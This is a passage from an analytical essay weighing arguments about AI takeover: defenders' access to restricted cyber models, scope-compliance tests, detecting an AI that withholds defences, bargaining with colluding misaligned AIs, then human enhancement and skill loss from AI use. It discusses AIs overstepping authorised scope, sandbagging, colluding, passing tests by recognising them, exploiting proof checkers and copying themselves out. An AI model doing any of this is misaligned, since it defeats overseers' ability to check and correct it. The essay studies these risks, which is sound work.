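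Buterin's personal AI advisers would be further behind, since they would run on their users' own devices. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match what frontier models could do up to a year earlier. With a four-month doubling time, a full year's lag gives a ratio of 8, which would make an adviser considerably weaker than Buterin hopes.

### Access to the strongest models

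Defenders can't always use the best closed models, even when those models work well. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a month after pausing work on it under safety protocols, according to *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get access to its full hacking abilities. This keeps those abilities from criminals, but also from most people who defend computer systems.

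Some defenders get more through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security professionals. In August OpenAI split the programme into two tiers and gave the higher one a more advanced model (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*). In November it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find flaws and help repair them. At first, only selected customers of Daybreak Red, the part of the programme for testing systems by attacking them, could use it (Help Net Security, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*).

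Some security researchers say that the limits on Daybreak Blue, the part of Daybreak for defenders, put them at a disadvantage because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*). A more capable model doesn't help a defender if it refuses the task, as Hugging Face's staff found when the commercial models refused their requests.

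But people can benefit from a restricted model without using it themselves. OpenAI's researchers found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser with GPT-6 Cyber. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated all of them as high severity, and had already searched the same code with several generations of frontier models. OpenAI also developed working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and prepared repairs. According to The Vanguard USA, the Linux work cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 a flaw. Everyone who installs the repairs is safer, but they depend on OpenAI to choose which software to search and on its AI to report what it finds.

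### Whether the AI stays within its instructions

OpenAI has also held back a model because it did not trust the model's behaviour. At the end of September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Defenders therefore had to keep using an older model.

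GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents it as a model that stays "within the scope that researchers set". In a test that tempted the model with a forbidden target, it left the target alone in 99.93 per cent of runs. When it also had the safety instructions that OpenAI uses in deployment, it did so every time. Even a very low failure rate matters if there are many copies. Suppose 1,200 agents without those instructions each met one such temptation, and their choices were independent. The chance that at least one of them gave in would be

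1 − 0.9993^1200 = 57 per cent

The instructions may reduce this chance to nearly zero. But the test only measures how often a model oversteps its limits when it has an opportunity. A misaligned AI that recognised the test, or was waiting for a better opportunity, could get a perfect score.

### Withheld defences

Kokotajlo points out that nobody in the race ending of *AI 2027* ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so Buterin's loyal advisers could not exist in that story. Academics or a small company might work out in 2028 how to align a human-level AI. By then it could be too late, and the leading AI might hinder them, for example by promoting obstructive regulations.

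Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's co-authors, added that by 2028 people may only need a method for telling whether an AI is aligned, rather than an aligned AI itself. A misaligned AI would have to stop them from finding such a method, which could be difficult if the AI were only somewhat superhuman.

Davidson proposed a test for an AI that deliberately held back good defences. The company's staff could ask it for the fifty most promising defences and have human experts draw up their own fifty. If the experts came up with an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the staff would have some evidence of misalignment and could train the AI not to hold back. Suppose the AI hides five crucial defences and the experts have a 30 per cent chance of thinking of each one. If these chances are independent, the experts will think of at least one with a probability of

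1 − 0.7^5 = 83 per cent

A very capable AI might predict the experts' list, include everything on it and hide only the defences the experts would never think of. But people would at least get the defences they could have devised themselves, which include several of Buterin's, such as air filters. People can also test a filter without trusting whoever designed it.

Kokotajlo doubts that the staff would act on such evidence. He compares them with today's public, who don't want OpenAI to gain huge and unaccountable power. If the company's leaders cared a lot about preventing this, he says, they would be developing better forms of corporate governance and lobbying to make them compulsory. Hardly anyone treats their failure to do so as proof of bad intentions, because there is no consensus that they obviously should. A misaligned AI could similarly run defence projects for show and neglect only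 those that would stop it.

Lukas Finnveden thought the comparison underestimated the staff. In his view, their power over their AI is more like the power that the American government and civil society would have over OpenAI if they acted together. Kokotajlo granted that the situation would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI, but he had imagined leaders who trusted it and a few junior employees who didn't. Davidson doubted that a company would go to the trouble of running his test. The attitude of a few executives is therefore very important, because they decide whether anyone looks for evidence against the AI.

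### Bargaining with one of the AIs

Several misaligned AIs need not all take the same side. Finnveden, though, expects they would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and divide what they gained. A reader called GideonF replied that one of three AIs might prefer to help people defeat the other two in exchange for 80 per cent of all future resources.

To see when this would be attractive, let *p* be the chance that a takeover by *n* AIs succeeds, after which they share everything equally. People offer one AI a share *s*, and *q* is the chance that the AI would actually receive it. An AI that wants as much as possible should side with people if

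*q* × *s* > *p* / *n*

With three AIs and a 90 per cent chance of success, joining the takeover is worth 0.9 / 3 = 0.3 to each AI. An offer of 80 per cent is better if the AI thinks it has more than a 37.5 per cent chance of getting it, but an offer of 10 per cent is worse even if the AI is certain to get it.

Finnveden doubts that people would credibly offer such a large share, and he would consider giving it away a serious loss. Davidson answers that a small offer might be enough if the AI cared less about each further gain. An AI content with 1 per cent only has to decide whether people or the other AIs are more likely to let it have that much.

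Davidson thinks that people are well placed to make credible promises because they can rely on laws they are committed to upholding. AIs that lie and break the law to seize power have less reason to trust each other, and revolutionaries often turn on one another after they win. A single AI could also expose all the others. Finnveden replied that the AIs would try to ensure that each kept some bargaining power after the takeover. He also thought that people might eventually be unable to judge which AI was telling the truth. Davidson suggested that some evidence would be easy to understand, such as records of an AI trying to copy itself out of the company.

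The AIs might also be too similar to turn on each other. Demski points out that even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often helped their peers when they had nothing to gain, though nobody had offered them a reward for doing otherwise.

Thane Ruthenis, another participant, objected that unenhanced humans could not make a real bargain with a superintelligence. They couldn't enforce it or check that the AI meant to keep it, so the AI would betray them once they were no longer useful. He thought asking the AI for tools to verify or enforce the bargain would not help, since it would make tools that didn't work. The AI could even write a mathematical proof that exploited an error in the software that checked it, or a mistake people predictably make when reading it.

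If he is right, people would have to bargain with AI before any AI was that capable. A bargain with a less capable AI might last longer if each side delivered its part in stages and lost something by stopping early. But an AI that expected to become much stronger could keep to the terms until it did, then break them.

### Defences before the harm

Yudkowsky complains that people rarely build defences before harm occurs, and his complaint also applies to AI defenders. Events in 2026 give him some support. OpenAI trained a model on a simulation of the Hugging Face attack only after the real attack had happened. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) says that infighting in Washington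 and confusion about how to measure the risk have slowed preparations.

Some people have also acted early. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, delayed the public release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls. Mozilla had fixed many of the 81 Firefox flaws by the time OpenAI announced them. In these cases, defenders used AI before a known disaster, although the cases cover only a small part of the software in use.

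Repairing flaws early can create a new danger if users receive the repairs late. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox repairs into working attacks after Mozilla published them but before users received the update. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Attackers can use a published repair to find the flaw it fixes, and an open-weight model can now build the attack cheaply. A six-month lead in finding flaws therefore protects only users who install the repairs before attackers can exploit the flaws, which may take only days.

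### Spreading capability or controlling it

Buterin concludes that people should spread advanced AI widely, because defence is unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead. He thinks it is dangerous to oppose all open-weight models or to race to beat China. In his view, a single dominant AI would leave people without countermeasures if it became misaligned, and political pressure would probably tie it closely to the armed forces. Even if its makers aligned it at first, humanity's survival would depend on it staying aligned.

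He does not want faster progress at the frontier, even from open-weight developers. He would rather superintelligence came in ten years than in three, and in thirty rather than ten. To slow progress, he suggests a treaty to regulate the most advanced hardware. It would not exempt military projects, because he regards people close to the military as the main source of risk.

Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that hostility to open-weight models becomes riskier and that building one dominant AI is not the only way forward. But he thinks attack generally beats defence in the sense that matters here, so he would not rely on many weaker AIs to hold off a stronger one. He wants the most capable AIs at any given time to be trustworthy, and thinks it may be acceptable if less capable ones are not.

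Davidson argued that if Buterin is right, we should be much happier about a world in which only one company solves alignment, and should oppose merging all the companies into a single project. Suppose that each of five independent companies has a 20 per cent chance of making its AI trustworthy. If one trustworthy AI close to the frontier is enough, the chance of having one is

1 − 0.8^5 = 67 per cent

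If the leading AI has to be trustworthy, as Kokotajlo believes, the chance is still 20 per cent however many other companies there are. Merging the companies might raise that chance, because a single project with no competitors could spend more time on safety. The 67 per cent figure is also optimistic, because companies that use similar methods will tend to fail together.

Kokotajlo favours international regulation of the most advanced AI, and thinks it could work even if attack beats defence. He accepts that this would create one dominant authority, but only in roughly the sense that the United Nations Security Council is one. Noah Weinberger, then an undergraduate with a background in political science, replied that any of the Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions. Two of them, the United States and China, are the main rivals in AI. Weinberger thought agreements between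 middle powers, such as Canada and the European Union, were more likely.

People who work on present-day security disagree about whether spreading AI helps defenders. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, defends open-weight models by arguing that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated. He says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because hospitals can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

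Both have a point, because the lag affects different threats in opposite ways. Cutting it from six months to three would reduce a misaligned frontier AI's advantage over defenders with open-weight models from 2.8 to 1.7. But it would also halve the time hospitals have to prepare before criminals get similar tools. Daybreak is meant to give defenders more capable AI without giving it to everyone, but OpenAI decides who counts as a defender. If OpenAI's own model were the attacker, Daybreak would not help unless defenders also had AI from another source.

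Kokotajlo challenged Buterin, and later Davidson, to write an alternative to *AI 2027* that showed how people would get through it. He predicts that they would have trouble explaining who builds the AI advisers that resist the leading AI's persuasion. In his scenario, nobody has the technical ability to build them until 2028, and by then the leading AI may already be working to undermine whoever tries.

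## Whether human ability itself could rise or fall

If people can't count on having AI they trust, they might try to become more capable themselves. Their own ability would matter most if they had to switch off an AI that had turned against them and carry on without it. They could try to raise that ability by choosing embryos for their genes, connecting brains to computers, or running copies of human brains as software. All of these take time, and meanwhile people's existing skills could decline because machines do more of the work.

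### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and add up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants into a *polygenic score*, which predicts a trait such as height or intelligence. The parents then implant the embryo with the highest score. Compared with picking at random, the average gain is

gain in IQ points = *s* × *m*

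where *s* is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among one couple's embryos, and *m* is how far the best of the group stands above the average, in standard deviations. For 10 embryos *m* is about 1.54, for 100 it is 2.51 and for 1,000 it is 3.24.

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) assumes that predicted IQ has a standard deviation of 7.5 points among the embryos. It estimates that selecting the best of 10 embryos would gain 11.5 points, the best of 100 would gain 18.8, and the best of 1,000 would gain 24.3. A hundred times as many embryos therefore only about doubles the gain. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, compares 11.5 points to the difference between a clerical and a professional job.

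A value of 7.5 requires a score that explains about half of the variation in IQ, and no existing score does. If *r* is the correlation between the score and IQ in the general population, then

*s* = 15 × *r* / √2

because IQ has a standard deviation of 15, and siblings vary genetically only half as much as the population does. According to King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict*, scores explain up to 18 per cent of the differences between people in cognitive and educational outcomes, but most studies compare people from different families. Some of what the scores pick up is the effect of growing up in a particular home, which doesn't help parents choose between their own embryos.

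A sceptical analysis, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, estimates that published genetic scores explain 4.9 per cent of the variance in IQ within families, and that the best possible score of this type would explain 14 per cent. One company has since reported a correlation of about 0.45 among siblings, or 20 per cent of the variance, after correcting for the unreliability of short IQ tests. Without that correction, the figure is about 13 per cent, close to the estimated maximum. The company keeps its method secret, so outsiders can't check the score. The table shows what each figure would mean for parents.

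| Share of variation in IQ that the score explains | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% (published scores) | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| 14% (sceptic's maximum) | 6.1 | 10.0 | 12.9 |
| 20% (company's corrected claim) | 7.3 | 11.9 | 15.4 |
| 50% (Shulman and Bostrom) | 11.5 | 18.8 | 24.3 |

Couples typically have about five embryos to choose from, and few have even 10. The best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, allowed for these losses in two groups of IVF patients and estimated gains of only 0.39 and 0.68 IQ points with the genetic scores available in 2016. The gain would be larger with today's scores. *How to Make Superbabies* reports that Heliospect, a company that offered selection for intelligence, expected 3 to 7 points. For comparison, when one person takes an IQ test twice,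 a month apart, the two results differ by 8 points on average.

A small average gain would produce many more exceptionally able people. If a whole generation gained 7 IQ points, about four times as many people would score above 145. But *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* argues that probably no more than about 10 per cent of Americans would ever use IVF, and at that rate the number would rise by only about a third.

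Much larger gains would require iterated embryo selection, which Shulman first described in its current form in 2009, according to *Iterated embryo selection*. A laboratory would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and repeat. Each generation might take six months or less instead of 25 years, so ten might fit into five years. Nobody can do this yet. In 2025 a team in Oregon made human eggs using the nuclei of skin cells, but the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts iterated selection more than ten years away, at a guessed cost of $1 million to $100 million.

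The method might also reach biological limits before it ran out of useful genes. The LessWrong post *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* describes enormous potential in the existing human gene pool, but acknowledges that birth canal size and metabolism would probably be such limits. Scores based on people alive today may also predict poorly for someone far outside the present range.

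Editing an embryo's genes directly would not require many embryos. But each edit adds little to ability, can damage the cell, and works only if researchers know which variants affect ability rather than merely correlate with it.

### Connecting brains to computers

A brain-computer interface could help people who are already adults. Surgeons place electrodes on or in the brain, and software learns which patterns of electrical activity go with which intended movements or words.

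The best results with brain implants are in people who can no longer speak or move. In 2023 a Stanford team let a woman with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles, communicate at 62 words a minute, though the software got about a quarter of the words wrong. A year later a team at the University of California, Davis, implanted 256 electrodes in a man with the same disease. The software identified 97.5 per cent of his intended words correctly from a vocabulary of 125,000, at about 32 words a minute. In 2025 the Davis team turned the man's brain activity directly into a synthetic voice almost instantly. Listeners understood nearly 60 per cent of the words, against 4 per cent when he spoke unaided. Neuralink reported in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials, in which they control computers by thought.

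These devices restore lost abilities. Ordinary conversation runs at roughly 150 words a minute, so a healthy person would gain nothing from the speech devices.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a faster connection would help much. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they note that a screen already sends information from the internet into the brain, and that the visual system absorbs it well. To teach a skill faster than reading does, a device would have to fit the new material into the person's existing beliefs and habits. As far as they know, scientists are a long way from decoding the brain's "data format" for thoughts and beliefs. They add that if scientists began to decode it, AI researchers might use the half-understood results before anyone could build a working device.

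### Copying a brain

Whole-brain emulation would avoid the limits of living tissue. Researchers would scan a brain in enough detail to record its cells and connections, then simulate it on a computer closely enough that the simulation thought as the person did. Emulated people could copy themselves and, on fast enough hardware, think faster than any living person, so humans would have two of the advantages that most worry people about AI.

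Brain scanning has advanced. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In 2025 the MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. A whole mouse brain is roughly 500 times as large as that sample, and a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's.

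Simulation is further behind, because a map of connections leaves out much of what determines how a brain behaves, such as the strength of each connection and how it changes with experience. Scientists mapped the 302 neurons of a small worm in 1986 and still can't reproduce all of its behaviour from the map. A simplified model built on the fly map treated all the neurons as nearly identical, yet it correctly predicted which of them help to trigger feeding when the fly tastes sugar. In 2025 researchers used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons. But they built it from general data about mouse brains, so it was not a copy of any one mouse's mind.

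Nobody has emulated the complete mind of any animal, so there is no trend to use in predicting when a human mind could be emulated. AI might speed up the work considerably, since it is good at tasks like tracing neurons through millions of images. But an AI able to finish the project soon might already be the AI that people were worried about.

### Sixty doublings

An embryo that parents choose today will be an adult in about 20 years. If AI capability doubles every four months, as in the lag model, the number of doublings in that time is

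20 × 12 / 4 = 60

Sixty doublings would multiply capability by 2^60, about a billion billion. This figure is not credible, because the trend behind it covers only about two years and the calculation extends it for another twenty. The trend is also in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Doubling 16 hours sixty times gives a task that would take a person about two million billion years, over a hundred thousand times the age of the universe. The measure would become meaningless long before that. Growth also depends on chips, electricity and money, none of which can keep doubling for long at such a rate.

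The comparison is useful even if the trend doesn't last. If AI improved at this rate for only two more years and then stopped permanently, the length of tasks it could complete would have doubled six times, a 64-fold increase. A child who was an embryo at the start would be about 15 months old. Task lengths and IQ points have no common unit, so the comparison can't be used to estimate the size of the final gap. It does show that embryo selection can't affect a conflict within the next two decades, whatever its eventual benefits. Embryo selection could matter only if AI progress stalled or people stopped it.

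### Smarter people during a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to be far ahead by the time anyone can greatly enhance a person. They compare enhanced humans racing against AI to cyborg horses, built with the technology of 1908, racing against the Model T, Ford's first mass-market car. It may be possible in principle to build a cyborg horse that keeps up with the fastest racing car. But engineers would not have built one before they had racing cars, or at around the same time, even if they had started up to twenty years before the Model T.

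The analogy leaves out the Model T's owners, who used the car and did not compete with it. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that people will use AI in much the same way. But Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about an AI that no longer takes directions, and the analogy seems fair for that case. Building a machine from scratch can be easier than improving an animal whose workings nobody fully understands. In 1993, Vinge expected that improving humans would be easier than building AI, but so far AI has advanced much faster than human enhancement.

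They nevertheless want humanity to invest much more in human enhancement, as they explain in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another page of the supplement. They hope smarter people could work out how to build a safe superintelligence. They think the problem can be solved, but that today's researchers can't yet tell a real solution from one that only looks right. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who sincerely believed they were close to making gold, though a mistake about superintelligence, unlike an alchemist's, might kill everyone.

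Yudkowsky and Soares use Einstein, who worked out general relativity from a few early hints in the evidence, as their example of what people need. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might notice when they were fooling themselves and stop expecting bad ideas to work. Yudkowsky and Soares think such people would be easier to trust than an AI because they would have the same kind of brain and the same basic emotions as everyone else. They consider the plan the most promising of several that humanity should try, but say it is very uncertain whether it would work.

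Yudkowsky and Soares insist that the plan to enhance human researchers can't run alongside AI development. Enhanced researchers would need years or decades to solve the problem, and in a race they would have no more time than anyone else, so AI companies would have to close first. They say that people who dislike enhancement can still support the halt and argue about the rest later. They also don't want to give up on advanced technology. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky says that he spent several years trying to bring about AI as fast as possible, and that he and Soares both still dream of "wonderful transhumanist futures".

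Governments would have to enforce the halt to AI research for 30 or 40 years, while existing chips and known AI methods remained available. If the enhanced researchers began as embryos, they would need about 20 years to grow up and perhaps another five to ten to become experts. Developing iterated selection would add ten years or more. Enhancing adults would shorten the wait, but nobody has shown that it can be done. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that narrow AI for biotechnology might speed up the work, but the ban would then have to allow some AI research and stop the rest.

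If the plan worked, premise 3 would be false, because the people who eventually faced a superintelligence would be more capable than we are. They would have used the extra ability to avoid a conflict.

### Merging with AI

Others hope to avoid a choice between humans and AI by merging the two. Musk has presented Neuralink as a way for people to keep up with AI by joining with it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued in a 2017 essay that a merger might be the best outcome for humans, because two species will come into conflict if both want something only one can have. If AI became part of people, any improvement in AI would improve them too, so the capability gap that the takeover argument relies on would never develop.

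One difficulty is that the brain stays slow. Suppose that a share *b* of the thinking still happens in the brain, and that a machine does the rest *s* times faster. Then

speed compared with the brain alone = 1 / (*b* + (1 − *b*) / *s*)

If the brain does 1 per cent of the thinking and the machine is ten thousand times faster, the pair is about 99 times as fast as the brain alone. However fast the machine becomes, the pair can't exceed 100 times the brain's speed. An AI working by itself would be ten thousand times as fast as the brain. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point when they ask what good it would do a person to control ten computers by thought if an AI could control a million of them, ten thousand times faster.

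People could make a merged brain and AI faster by leaving less of the work to the brain. But the less the brain does, the more the outcome depends on the AI's goals, and merging with an AI does nothing to align it. A misaligned AI with a direct connection to someone's brain might be harder to resist than one that could only send messages. Merging therefore seems more useful once people know how to make AI trustworthy than as a substitute for learning how.

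### Enhanced people and power

Emulations and enhanced people might themselves try to take control, as Carl Shulman warned in a 2010 paper on emulation. Copies of one person would share that person's aims and memories, so they might cooperate far more closely than any ordinary group, and even sacrifice themselves for one another. Whoever controlled the first emulation could quickly make many copies of one loyal expert. Most people could then lose control of their future, even though this would not be an AI takeover in the usual sense.

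Yudkowsky and Soares accept that worrying about a power grab by enhanced people is "entirely reasonable". They think the risk is manageable if the people are visibly altruistic to begin with, if their intelligence rises slowly, and if they work in a well-designed institution. They consider managing this risk far easier than controlling an AI with an inhuman mind.

They are probably right about which is easier, but human motives are not much of a guarantee, since every dictator so far has had an ordinary human brain. Someone much cleverer than the people judging them could also pretend to be altruistic, just as a misaligned AI could behave well during tests. Enhanced children would at least grow up over two decades among people who could get to know them, and they couldn't copy themselves. Emulations might arrive with much less warning. Another concern is that iterated selection would cost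 tens of millions of dollars each time, so governments and billionaires would decide who the enhanced people were.

### Losing skills to machines

Assuming that human capability stays fixed can also lead us to overestimate humans. If people stop practising a skill because AI does it for them, they may be worse at it by the time of a conflict than they are now. Gradual takeover scenarios depend on this sort of loss, and several studies have looked for early signs of it in individuals.

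The most discussed study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, comparing procedures done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent), a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 10.5). The review found no other direct evidence of such a decline.

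*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out several objections that critics have raised to the study. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas found per procedure also didn't fall significantly, though it should have if the doctors had lost skill.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, June 2026). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

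| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in detection between the periods before and after AI use in either group. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The corresponding figure from Poland was 0.69, for adenomas. The Norwegian result counts against a loss that large but can't exclude a smaller one. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, which makes their results less certain. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a study of 4,712 patients at one centre, also found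 no decline in procedures without AI. A few months of AI help probably doesn't make experienced doctors worse.

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school different kinds of help while they practised mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam that nobody could use AI for. Another group used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help instead of answers. They did 127 per cent better in practice than pupils without AI, and about as well in the exam.

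Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar pattern in adults when they asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant. According to *Brainrot* (2026), those with AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading code and finding errors in it, especially if they used the assistant passively. They were also not significantly faster.

How people use the AI seems to matter more than whether they use it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), volunteers solved logic puzzles, first with the option of asking a simulated AI for help and then without it. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone. Weaker solvers may have asked more often, but after a statistical adjustment for ability, later skill was linked mainly to how much reasoning people had done themselves, not how often they had asked. Some training with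 AI may even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who had learned colonoscopy with AI got better results, although the study included only six doctors.

All these studies are short, and they don't all measure the same thing. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines the effect on skill more strictly, as the difference between how well people decide without AI after using it repeatedly and how well they would have decided if they had never used it. The Turkish experiment comes close to measuring this because it had a comparison group without AI. The Polish study compared doctors with their own past results, so other changes over the same period could have affected its findings.

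Failing to learn a skill could matter more in the long run than losing one. If careers last 40 years and experts' ages are evenly spread, half of today's experts will retire in the next 20. A field whose newcomers never learned to work without AI would then have half as many experts who could, even if none of the older ones had forgotten anything. An embryo chosen today would also take about 20 years to grow up.

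People can prevent some of this loss of skill by continuing to practise. In 2013 the American aviation regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because it was concerned that they relied too much on the autopilot. But *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) points out that when a person is worse at the job than the AI, every task the person does lowers the quality of the work. The drop in quality grows as the AI improves. A company that never expects to lose its AI has little reason to have its staff practise, and they may not find out what they can no longer do until they have to switch the AI off.
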